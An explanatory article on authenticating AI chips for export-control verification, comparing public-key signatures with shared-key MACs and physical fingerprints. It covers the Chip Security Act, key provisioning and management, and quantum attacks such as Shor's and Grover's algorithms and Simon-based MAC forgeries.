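# Authenticating AI chips with shared secret keys or physical fingerprints instead of public-key signatures

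## What chips must prove, and why signatures may fail

Chip governance means rules on the location, use or ownership of AI chips that the chips themselves help to check or enforce. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export to China, but an export licence does little to control chips after they have shipped. A regulator, the manufacturer or, in more ambitious schemes, a treaty body might then want to check where a chip is or what it is running. This party, called the verifier, can either send an inspector to the data centre or query the chip over a network.

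When a chip answers over a network, the verifier depends on cryptography to know which chip the answer came from. Most proposals use public-key signatures for this, but a large quantum computer could forge the kind that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, builds into its hardware today. The alternatives are secret keys shared by the chip and the verifier, and circuits whose small manufacturing differences serve as a fingerprint.

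### Three tasks and two directions

Location checks have drawn the most political interest of the tasks a chip might perform. The verifier's server sends the chip a nonce, a value used only once. The chip computes a reply from the nonce and a key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through optical fibre. The nonce stops anyone from preparing replies in advance, and the key stops a decoy computer near the server from answering for a chip elsewhere. The check locates the key, so it establishes the chip's location only if the key exists nowhere else. According to the former engineer Tim Fist, cited by TechSpot, this method can identify which country a chip is in. A smuggler can delay a reply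 but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is inconclusive.

Attestation is a chip's authenticated report of its identity and the software it runs. The chip computes a hash of its firmware (a short value that changes if any bit of the firmware changes) and sends it with proof of its identity. The verifier compares the hash with a list of known-good values. A usage licence is a message from an authority that allows a particular chip to run, for instance until 1 March. The chip checks that the message is genuine before it starts work. Without a valid licence, it stays off or runs slowly.

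Location checks and attestation carry evidence from the chip to the verifier, while a licence carries permission from the authority to the chip. In 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules for both tracking chips and stopping unlicensed ones from booting.

Who has to keep a secret depends on who signs. When a chip signs evidence, the chip holds the secret and the verifier needs only public information, so a thief who copies the verifier's files gains nothing. When an authority signs licences, the authority holds the secret and every chip can carry the same public key, so an owner who opens a chip and reads all its contents still cannot write a licence. Both protections depend on having separate private and public keys, so a shared secret provides neither.

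### The Chip Security Act

The location check is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require companies such as NVIDIA to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a plan to confirm the presence of chips through cryptographic challenges, using technology the chips already contain.

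The version under discussion in late 2026 is looser. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three acceptable mechanisms: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies (their own declarations, not the cryptographic kind), and a signal that the GPU sends when it comes online. Only the signal needs the cryptography discussed here, so whether chips would need it depends on which mechanisms the Commerce Department would choose to require.

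The bill is not law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of passing. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Foster intends to introduce a separate bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

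The two sides disagree about whether tracking would work, though they are partly arguing about different things. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster, a legislator, recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He says the company put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that it did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on the company's H100 chips. It adds that trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first.

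NVIDIA's conduct is better evidence than any of these statements. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs ("neoclouds") to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the method as a mix of server telemetry and communications latency. Tracking chips is therefore plainly feasible when the customer cooperates, but it is harder when the owner is trying to cheat, and it then depends mainly on the keys.

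### How a signature ties an answer to a chip

A signature scheme gives each signer two linked keys. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can go to anyone, since it only checks them. NVIDIA uses the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, ECDSA, on a standard curve called P-384. A curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Everyone knows a starting point G and the number n of different points that one can reach by adding G to itself. The private key is a random whole number d below n, and the public key is the point

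Q = dG,

that is, G added to itself d times. A computer gets from d to Q in a fraction of a second. Going back from Q to d is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and on P-384 the best known method for ordinary computers takes about 2^192 steps, which is hopeless.

To sign a message, the chip hashes it to a number z and picks a fresh secret number k. It computes the point kG and keeps that point's first coordinate, r. It then computes

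s = (z + rd)/k modulo n

and sends the pair (r, s). The verifier computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and accepts if its first coordinate is r. This works because Q = dG, so the sum comes to ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG again. Signing takes d, while checking takes only Q.

Anyone can generate a key pair, so a public key alone doesn't prove that it belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer links a key to a chip by signing a certificate, a short statement that this public key belongs to that device. Certificates usually form a chain, in which a root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the next, down to the device. A verifier that trusts the root can then check millions of chips without storing a record for any of them.

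In its Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into the silicon at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. For the algorithm one has to look at the parts around the GPU. NVIDIA's documentation of the switch trays in its GB200 systems, which connect the GPUs to one another, gives ECDSA P-384 for every component that signs. NVIDIA publishes no complete specification, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together the working of the earlier Hopper GPUs from scattered sources. A user's outline on the company's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the general order of events on Hopper:

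1. The verifier generates a nonce.
2. The driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the driver and firmware.
3. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificate and checks the chain, including whether anyone has revoked a certificate in it.
4. It checks the signature on the report against that certificate.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values.

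Two details matter more for governance than for the cloud customers who use this system today. First, the 256-bit nonce is optional on the switch trays, and if the requester supplies none, a management controller in the tray generates one. That is fine for a customer who trusts the machine, but the tray's owner controls the controller, so a distant regulator who accepted such a nonce could not tell a fresh report from an old recording. Second, NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates, according to its documentation for these parts (NVIDIA, 2026), so any government that relied on the system would depend on one company's root key.

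### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Everything above depends on the difficulty of computing d from Q. Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, removes that difficulty for quantum computers. It uses the function f(a, b) = aG + bQ, which anyone can compute from public values. Because Q = dG, the function equals (a + bd)G, so it returns the same point whenever a increases by d, the private key, and b decreases by 1. An ordinary computer would have to find two matching inputs by chance among an astronomical number of them. A quantum computer can evaluate f on a superposition of all pairs (a, b), then use an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to reveal the pattern and simple arithmetic to get d. The work grows as a modest power of the key's length instead of exponentially.

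The attacker needs only the public key in the chip's certificate, not physical access to the chip. Once they recover the private key d, they can sign any report, and the verifier's check will pass because the signature is mathematically the same as one from the chip. Recovering one device key lets an attacker impersonate one chip, while recovering the manufacturer's root key lets them certify chips that do not exist. Chips also check signatures on licences, so an attacker who recovered an authority's licence-signing key could unlock every chip that carries the matching public key.

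*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. That is nearly 20 times lower than earlier estimates. Physical qubits are the noisy hardware units, and error correction combines many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The attack needs at most 1,200 or 1,450 logical qubits, depending on the circuit. The estimate assumes superconducting hardware that makes one error in a thousand operations and connects each qubit only to its neighbours on a flat chip. The team withheld the circuits for fear of misuse but published a cryptographic proof that they exist.

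Outsiders have since partly confirmed it. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) cites an openly published design from June that needs similar resources for the central step, and an open competition that had improved on a reference version of that step by more than half by late July. It also cites newer error-correcting codes that could substantially reduce the number of physical qubits, though nobody has yet scaled them to large processors. Different hardware may therefore need fewer qubits than the Google paper's figure.

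These numbers are for 256-bit curves, but NVIDIA uses P-384, a 384-bit curve. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) discusses a curve with 381-bit coordinates, for which some quantum registers grow by half and the attack needs modestly more resources. The increase should be larger for P-384 because its private keys are longer too. Breaking P-384 seems to take roughly 1.5 times as many qubits and three to four times as many operations as breaking a 256-bit curve, which would delay an attack only slightly if resource estimates keep falling by factors of 20.

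Existing quantum computers are far too small to break such curves. Gershteyn and Alber put the best of them at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones, while even the most aggressive estimate of what an attack needs is 400 to 500 times as many physical qubits. They forecast about a one-in-six chance that a capable machine will arrive by 2035 and about a 60% chance by 2050. The 2035 figure is rough, since it ranges from 8% to 24% depending on how much weight they give to expert surveys relative to hardware trends.

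A quantum computer's speed matters less here than in the cryptocurrency cases that these papers study. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, which could steal a Bitcoin payment in the minutes before it settles, from slower ones such as trapped ions, which could attack only keys that have been public for a long time. A device key fused at the factory is public for the chip's whole life, so even a slow machine could attack it. But forging a signature is useful only if someone still checks that signature, and many GPUs sold in 2026 will be obsolete by 2035. The more serious risk is to root keys, licence-signing keys and chips designed over the next several years, under rules that Congress is writing now.

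One response is to use post-quantum signatures, which keep the public-key structure but rest on mathematical problems for which nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm. Another is to give up key pairs. The chip and verifier would hold the same secret key, and the chip would answer a nonce with a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of that key can compute or check. Shor's algorithm would have no public key to start from, and Grover's search, the best general quantum attack, only speeds up guessing. But the verifier could then produce every answer that the chip can, and a chip that checks licences would contain the key that makes them. How would sharing a secret affect both security and trust between the parties?

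## Message authentication codes and their keys

A message authentication code (MAC) lets two parties who share a secret key check each other's messages. Key generation picks a random key K. Tagging computes a short tag T from K and a message M. Verification takes K, M and T and accepts or rejects, usually by recomputing the tag and checking that it matches T. A correct tag shows that a holder of the key made it and that nobody has changed the message since. Since both parties can compute tags, a tag can't show an outsider which of them made it.

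Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with an imaginary contest. An attacker without the key chooses as many messages as they like and receives the correct tag for each. To win, they must produce a correct tag for a message they haven't asked about. A MAC is unforgeable under chosen messages if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. A GPU's owner is in much the same position as this attacker, since they can feed the chip millions of nonces of their own and record the replies. If the MAC is secure, those recordings won't help them answer the verifier's next nonce.

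### How HMAC computes a tag

HMAC, which Hugo Krawczyk, Mihir Bellare and Ran Canetti designed in 1996, builds a MAC out of an ordinary hash function. With SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes, the tag is

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

Here H is SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings, and K₀ is the key padded with zeros to 64 bytes, the size of the blocks SHA-256 reads. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 36 and 5C (in hexadecimal), each repeated 64 times, and ⊕ flips each bit of the key where the constant has a 1. The chip hashes the message with one variant of the key, then hashes the result with the other variant.

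HMAC hashes twice because a single pass, H(K ‖ M), would be insecure. SHA-256 processes a message block by block and outputs its whole internal state after the last block. An attacker with the single-pass tag for M could resume hashing from that state and get a correct tag for a longer message that begins with M, without knowing K. HMAC's outer hash prevents this by hiding the state of the inner hash.

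*Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a key of at least 128 bits. It cites proofs that forging a tag under HMAC-SHA-256 takes about 2^128 computations, provided that the core function of SHA-256 looks random to anyone without the key. Finding a 256-bit key by trial and error takes about 2^256. The draft is meant to replace a standard from 2008. NIST proposed in 2025 to withdraw the older standard because its text was out of date, not because anyone had broken HMAC.

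A chip that already has circuits for the AES cipher can instead use AES-CMAC, which NIST also approves. AES-CMAC runs the message through the cipher block by block and produces a tag of up to 16 bytes.

### One exchange between verifier and chip

Suppose that the verifier and a chip share the key K. An attestation then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random 32-byte nonce N and sends it to the chip.
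2. The chip assembles a report R with the hashes of its firmware and computes T = HMAC(K, N ‖ ID ‖ R), where ID is its own identifier.
3. The chip sends back ID, R and T.
4. The verifier looks up the key for that ID, recomputes the tag using the nonce it sent, and compares the result with T.
5. If the tags match, the verifier compares the hashes in R with its known-good values.

Because the tag covers R, the owner cannot substitute a more favorable report in transit. The three fields covered by the tag need fixed lengths or length markers. Otherwise, two different reports could form the same string when their fields are joined, and so get the same tag.

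Apart from the tag, the procedure is the same as with signatures. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, specifies a report format for chips based on designs from the British company Arm. A chip can protect the same report with either a signature or a MAC. The format requires a nonce of at least 32 bytes, whereas NVIDIA's switch trays treat the nonce as optional. The specification advises against MACs because of the cost of managing the keys.

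For chips that compute their identifier from the shared key, Arm's *Initial Attestation report* recommends hashing the key twice. Hu, in *Symmetric key algorithm based Initial Attestation*, explains that hashing it only once could let anyone forge a chip's reports. HMAC replaces any key longer than 64 bytes with the key's hash, so if that hash were also the identifier, the chip would be publishing the value HMAC uses as its key. Using a serial number unrelated to the key avoids the problem.

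An attacker without the key can still guess tags. With N attempts at a λ-bit tag, the chance of success is N/2^λ. Sönmez Turan and Brandão give the example of a system that shortens its tags to 64 bits and tolerates a forgery risk of 2^−40, about one in a trillion. It must stop using a key after 2^24 failed attempts, or about 17 million. At one attempt per second, reaching that limit takes 194 days. A faster computer doesn't help the attacker, who can check a guess only by submitting it to the verifier.

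A limit on failures is awkward for AI chips, though. The factory burns the key in permanently, so retiring the key means retiring the chip's identity, and anyone able to send invalid messages in the chip's name could force this. Sending all 32 bytes of the tag is simpler. Even 2^64 guesses would then succeed with a probability of only 2^−192, and the extra 24 bytes would add almost no load to a data-centre network.

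### One key, five million keys or a master key

The exchange works the same way however many chips share K, but its value depends heavily on that number. Take a fleet of five million AI chips with 32-byte keys:

| Arrangement | Secret data the verifier needs | Secret inside each chip | Does the key identify one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | 32 bytes | The key to the whole fleet | No |
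| Independent random keys | 160 MB | Its own device key | Yes |
| Keys derived from a master key | 32 bytes | Its own device key | Yes |

If all chips share one key, a correct tag shows only that some chip in the fleet made it. The ID in the message is reliable only as long as every chip's firmware inserts the right one, and anyone who extracts the key from a single chip can impersonate any of the five million. A regulator looking for smuggled chips wants to identify individual chips, whereas shared keys are useful for keeping devices anonymous. Richardson (2023), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes phones that carry the same key pair across large batches, so that a phone can prove its model without revealing which phone it is.

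Independent random keys solve this, and the verifier's 160 MB list of them would fit on any phone. But the whole list must stay secret, and it grows with each chip made, so someone has to keep delivering new keys from the factory to the verifier without leaks for as long as production lasts.

A master key removes the deliveries. The factory computes the device key of chip i as

K_i = KDF(K_M, ID_i),

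where K_M is the master key and KDF is a key derivation function. HMAC itself can do this job: K_i = HMAC(K_M, "device key" ‖ ID_i). Chen, in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, sets out NIST's approved methods. Only K_i goes into the chip. When a chip reports its ID, the verifier recomputes K_i on the spot and then checks the tag.

Deriving device keys this way is safe because HMAC acts as a pseudorandom function, so nobody without K_M can tell its outputs from random values. An attacker who extracts a thousand device keys still learns nothing about the next one or about K_M. A careless formula would lose that protection, as Route Fifty (2008) noted when NIST first drafted its rules. For instance, if the factory used K_i = K_M ⊕ ID_i, anyone with one device key could XOR it with the public ID to recover the master key. The chip can also derive separate keys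 from K_i for attestation and location checks. Sönmez Turan and Brandão forbid using a message-authentication key for anything else, so a chip that also needs to encrypt data should derive another key for that.

The gap between random and derived keys is smaller than it appears in the table, because the verifier can encrypt the 160 MB file of random keys under a single 32-byte key. A thief would then need both the file and that key, whereas a thief with the master key could derive every chip's key from its public ID. Random keys also let the verifier permanently destroy the key of a scrapped chip. Derived keys are easier to manage, and there is no large file to lose. For a regulator more worried about theft than administrative work, random keys in an encrypted file look like the better choice.

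### Getting the key into the chip

Putting a key into a chip at manufacture is called provisioning. NVIDIA already provisions its Blackwell GPUs with private signing keys, so the hardware for this already exists. The key's bits can be stored in fuses or antifuses. A fuse is a thin conducting link on the chip. A strong current drives atoms out of the link and raises its resistance, which changes a 0 into a 1. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, and a high voltage creates a conducting path through it. Both keep their state without power, and there is no practical way to reverse either change. A 256-bit key takes 256 fuses or antifuses, plus some for error correction.

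The factory then has to lock the key so that only the chip's own MAC circuit can read it and nobody can program it further. Without the lock on programming, the owner could learn the key by blowing the fuses one at a time and checking whether the chip's tag for a fixed message changed. Blowing a fuse sets its bit to 1, so the tag would change only if the bit had been 0. After 256 steps, the owner would know the original key, although the copy in the chip would be ruined.

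A shared key is harder to keep from people at the factory than a private signing key. Richardson describes two main methods for protecting a signing key. The chip can generate the key pair itself and release only the public half, although its random number generator may be poor. Or factory equipment can generate the key, install it at once and never store it, so a thief has little time to steal it. The verifier needs a shared key too, so one generated on the chip has to leave the chip at least once. If factory equipment generates the shared key, it can discard its copy only if the verifier can recompute the key from a master key. The factory then needs either the master key, inside a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without releasing them), or a supply of device keys from wherever the master key is kept. Encryption does little to protect a device key as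 it is loaded into the chip, since a blank chip has no key to decrypt it with.

Many Intel processors contain both kinds of fused key for SGX, a feature that runs programs in protected memory. Intel generates the root seal key at random, burns it into the processor and says it removes all traces of the key from its own systems. It keeps a copy of the root provisioning key because, as Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains, remote attestation depends on Intel knowing it. According to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a security module at an offline facility generates the provisioning keys, and Intel stores all of them in databases. Customers have to trust that Intel has deleted the seal keys and keeps the provisioning keys safe.

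More companies are involved in making an AI chip. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, TSMC makes most of the silicon in Taiwan, and other firms do some of the packaging, testing and board assembly. A regulator that wanted keys unknown to NVIDIA would have to put its own security module on a test line, probably abroad, and make sure the equipment between the module and the chip kept no copies of the keys.

### What the verifier has to protect

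The verifier's key store is its database of device keys or the hardware that holds its master key. According to Ban (2020), in *Symmetric key based device attestation*, a presentation for Arm, a database of shared keys needs both secrecy and integrity (protection against changes), while the public-key database used in a signature scheme needs only integrity. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, NIST's draft guidance for federal agencies, make the same distinction and include master keys among those that need secrecy.

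Integrity is easier to check than secrecy. An attacker who can alter a list of public keys can replace a chip's key with their own and impersonate that chip. But if the verifier publishes the list, anyone who kept an earlier copy can spot the altered entry. Copying secret device keys leaves them unchanged, so the theft may go unnoticed until someone recognises a forged answer, if anyone does. The maker of a widely used login token suffered such a theft in 2011.

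Certificates replace the whole list of public keys (about 245 MB for five million compressed P-384 keys) with one root public key. This saves as much space as using a master key, and the manufacturer can publish the root public key on its website, which it can't do with a master key.

Signature schemes also have a central secret, the private key that signs the certificates, but the manufacturer needs it only to certify new keys and can keep a root key offline. A MAC verifier needs the device keys or the master key for every check. Ban warns that a key database may therefore need a network connection, which makes it a valuable target. A hardware security module reduces the risk because the verifier's server can use it to check tags without having access to the key. But an intruder who controls the server can also use the module to generate tags, and can forge answers until someone notices.

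For location checks, the verifier can keep the keys offline. The expected tag depends only on the nonce and the chip's ID, so an isolated machine can prepare the nonces and tags in advance. One check per chip per day for a month requires 150 million nonce-tag pairs, or 9.6 GB. A thief who broke into the online server would get the tags for the unused nonces but no keys. Preparing tags in advance is less convenient for attestation because the tag also covers the report, so the verifier would need a separate tag for every combination of firmware it accepts.

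## Shared keys against a quantum computer

A chip that shares a secret key with its verifier has no public key for Shor's algorithm to attack, so a quantum attacker has to guess the secret key. The chip's owner can check guesses in private by sending the chip a nonce, recording the tag, and testing candidate keys on their own computers until one reproduces the tag. With 128-bit keys this takes about 2^127 attempts on average, far too many for ordinary computers. Grover's 1996 search algorithm needs only about 2^64 steps on a quantum computer. AES-128, the AES cipher with 128-bit keys, would still be stronger than a cipher with 64-bit keys, contrary to a common belief, because an attacker can't divide Grover's steps among many machines as they could divide ordinary guesses.

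### Why 2^64 steps are out of reach

Grover search starts with a superposition of all N possible keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of finding that key when someone measures the machine. At first every amplitude is 1/√N. A step computes the tag under all the keys at once and flips the sign of the amplitude of the key that gives the recorded tag. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the correct key's amplitude by about 2/√N. After

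S = (π/4)√N

steps, that amplitude is close to 1 and a measurement almost certainly returns the correct key. For 128-bit keys, S is about 1.4 × 10^19.

Each step acts on the quantum state left by the previous one, so the steps have to run one after another. The attacker also can't save their progress, so a machine that loses its quantum state has to start again from the beginning, as Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024) point out in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

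Adding machines speeds up a quantum search much less than an ordinary one. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda gives the example of a processor that tests one 64-bit key every 5 nanoseconds. It would need 3,000 years to try every key, but 65,536 such processors would finish in 16 days with the same total number of guesses. If 65,536 quantum computers split a search for a 128-bit key, each has 2^112 keys to search, which takes about 2^56 steps. The search is only 256 times faster than with one quantum computer, and the total number of steps rises from 2^64 to 2^72.

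The number of machines needed for any deadline follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that one step has depth τ, meaning τ layers of gates that must run in sequence, and that no machine can run more than D layers. If m machines each search N/m keys, each needs S/√m steps, so its run has depth Sτ/√m. This fits within D only if

m ≥ (Sτ/D)².

Halving the depth limit therefore quadruples the number of machines needed and doubles the total work. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that no other way of running the search in parallel does fundamentally better.

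In 2016 NIST proposed three values for D, which it called MAXDEPTH, for judging quantum attacks. It estimated that a near-term quantum computer would take about a year to reach 2^40, current ordinary hardware a decade to reach 2^64, and a machine with atom-sized qubits and light-speed signals a thousand years to reach 2^96.

Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, derived the formula in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The derivation assumes Zalka's theorem. With a published AES-128 circuit for which τ is 15,040, the attack needs about 2^75 machines if the depth limit is 2^40, and 139,532,520 machines if it is 2^64. The table compares these results with those for the newer, shallower circuits that Sarah D. and Peter C. use, where τ is 731 for AES-128 and 1,025 for AES-256.

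| Depth limit D | Time at 1 microsecond per layer | Machines for AES-128, τ = 15,040 | Machines for AES-128, τ = 731 | Machines for AES-256, τ = 1,025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 13 days | 2^75.1 | 2^66.3 | 2^195.3 |
| 2^48 | 9 years | 2^59.1 | 2^50.3 | 2^179.3 |
| 2^64 | 585,000 years | 2^27.1 | 2^18.3 | 2^147.3 |
| 2^96 | 2.5 quadrillion years | 1 | 1 | 2^83.3 |

Even with about 140 million machines, the search would take 585,000 years at a microsecond per layer, or 585 years at a nanosecond per layer. The row for 2^48 is closer to what an attacker might attempt, but that search would need at least a million billion machines.

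Better circuits help the attacker because τ is squared in the formula. Even with a circuit that has only 232 layers of the slowest type of gate, Valsorda estimates that the attack would take 140 trillion machines, each with 724 error-corrected qubits, running for ten years. AI could also find better search methods. Karagiannis examined parallel search methods that an AI-guided program discovered in 2026 and found that they don't help an attacker who wants one particular key.

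Error correction adds much more hardware. Sarah D. and Peter C. estimate that an attack lasting just under two years would need about 4 × 10^24 physical qubits in total, whereas the Google-led estimate for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve is under 500,000. Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2^78.5 times the resources needed to break such a curve. That ratio is too high because it counts both qubits and time for AES but only gates for the curve. Including the curve attack's roughly 1,450 logical qubits lowers the ratio to about 2^68, which is still 300 billion billion.

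These estimates apply almost directly to AES-CMAC, which runs the cipher only twice to compute the tag of a short message. Testing a guess at an HMAC key takes more work because it requires running the core function of SHA-256 at least four times.

### What 256-bit keys add

Grover search needs about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. Even at NIST's highest depth limit, an attack on AES-256 would need about 10^25 quantum computers. *Impact of Quantum Computing on Symmetric Cryptography* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, cites an earlier ETSI finding that 256-bit ciphers will stay secure until at least 2050, even against an attacker who spends a fraction of a country's GDP. The 2025 report concludes that organisations should concentrate on replacing public-key cryptography.

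NIST doesn't ask anyone to double their key lengths. In guidance that Valsorda quotes, NIST expects that "AES 128 will remain secure for decades to come." Valsorda argues against switching to 256 bits because changing working systems takes effort away from the urgent work of replacing signatures and key exchange. That argument has little force for a chip that is still being designed, because the longer key needs 128 more fuses and nobody can lengthen a key after the chip leaves the factory.

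The extra length is most useful for the master key. Anyone who extracts one device key can search offline for the master key that produced it. That search is infeasible today against a 128-bit master key, but a master key may stay in use for several generations of chips.

An attacker might also try to recover any one of five million device keys. If all the chips tagged the same message, the attacker could compare each guess with five million recorded tags at once. In the best case, this would cut the number of machines needed by a factor of five million, although Karagiannis treats such figures as upper bounds because they leave out the work of making the comparisons. In the attestation exchange, each tag also covers the chip's ID, so no two chips tag the same message and the attacker has to compute a separate tag for each chip they test a guess against.

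### Attacks that need quantum queries

Grover search works on any MAC because it doesn't depend on how the MAC is built. Some MACs have a regular structure that lets a quantum computer attack them much faster than Grover search would. Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues showed this in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* (2016) for several widely used MACs, including CBC-MAC, the family AES-CMAC belongs to.

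CBC-MAC encrypts the first block of a message, XORs the second block into the result and encrypts again. For a message made of a fixed block A and a variable block x, the tag is

E′(E(x ⊕ E(A))),

where E and E′ are the cipher under two secret keys. Now take a different first block, B, and let s = E(A) ⊕ E(B). The messages A ‖ x and B ‖ (x ⊕ s) have the same tag for every x, because the difference s cancels out. An attacker who knows s can request the tag of the first message and attach it to the second, which is a forgery. With 128-bit blocks, an ordinary attacker would need about 2^64 queries to find two messages with the same tag and so learn s.

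Simon's algorithm, a forerunner of Shor's, finds s in a few hundred queries:

1. The attacker sends the MAC a superposition of all values of x, combined with both A and B.
2. The MAC returns the matching superposition of tags.
3. The attacker measures the tag, which leaves a superposition of the two messages that share it.
4. A further quantum operation and a measurement give one random linear equation in the bits of s.
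5. After enough rounds, the attacker solves the equations.

The attack on GMAC, the MAC in the widely used GCM encryption standard, is similar. For GMAC, s equals (A ⊕ B)·H, where H is a secret value derived from the key and the multiplication is in a finite field, so an attacker who finds s can compute H. GMAC mixes a fresh nonce into every tag, but this doesn't stop the attack because s is the same for every nonce. *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (Santoli and Schaffner, 2016) describes a related forgery on CBC-MAC that works when all messages have the same length. Longer keys don't help against any of these attacks, because the number of queries depends on the block size.

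All of these attacks require the device that holds the key to process a superposition of messages, which an ordinary chip can't do. It receives a message as voltages on wires and computes a single tag with transistors, so feeding a superposition to the chip would have the same effect as measuring it. The chip would tag one message, and the attacker would learn no more than from an ordinary query. Kaplan and colleagues mention measuring every incoming query as a possible defence and warn that this would take careful engineering in quantum devices, but in an AI chip it happens automatically.

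They also point out an exception when the attacker has the keyed algorithm as a program, with the key scrambled inside the code. The attacker can then run it on their own quantum computer and send it any superposition. A manufacturer should therefore never release a software version of the chip's MAC that contains a real key.

A weaker version of the attack needs only ordinary queries. *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (Bonnetain, Hosoyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can collect the device's answers, load them into a quantum computer and process them with a combination of Simon's and Grover's algorithms. Against the Even–Mansour cipher, which XORs one secret key into a message, scrambles the result in a publicly known way and XORs in a second key, the attack needs about 2^(n/3) queries for n-bit blocks. For 128-bit blocks, that is about 7 trillion queries,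 which an owner could collect in about 80 days if the chip answered a million per second.

The quantum computation that follows is still very large, at roughly 2^64 operations, and the method works only on schemes with a suitable structure. The method is a good reason not to design a new, lighter MAC for AI chips. HMAC is a more cautious choice than AES-CMAC because it is not among the schemes that Kaplan and colleagues broke, even when they allowed the attacker quantum queries.

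### Leakage followed by quantum search

An owner with the chip on a workbench can narrow the search for its key by measuring its power consumption, which varies slightly with the data it processes. Each recording, called a trace, makes some values of each key byte look more likely than others. If the owner sorts all possible keys from most to least likely, the true key's position in the list is its rank. Testing laboratories use the rank to measure how much security remains after such an attack. By a common rule of thumb, a rank below 2^48 counts as a full break, and a well-resourced attacker can search up to about 2^60 keys.

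Kotukh (2026), in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation*, considers an attacker who collects traces in the ordinary way and uses a quantum computer for the remaining key search. If the key has rank r, the search takes a number of steps proportional to √r, and Kotukh proves that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Other researchers had reported larger gains, but those were averages over many possible keys and don't apply to an individual device.

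The depth limit restricts this search too. A single machine can finish within D only if the rank is at most

(4D/πd)²,

where d is the depth of one step. With D = 2^40 and a published AES-128 circuit of depth 2,086, that comes to about 2^58.6. Below this rank the attacker gets the full square-root speed-up. For instance, a key of rank 2^56 costs them as much as an ordinary search through about 2^31 keys, which is easy. Above it they need more machines, and their advantage over an ordinary search stays at a factor of about 60 million, however large the rank.

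A few more traces are worth as much to an attacker as a factor of 60 million. Kotukh simulated an unprotected AES-128 device whose noise had eight times the variance of the signal. Each additional trace roughly halved the rank, so the quantum computer saved the attacker only about 22 traces at D = 2^40 and about 40 at D = 2^64. An owner who can request tags at will could collect that many in well under a second, and so would gain little from an expensive quantum computer.

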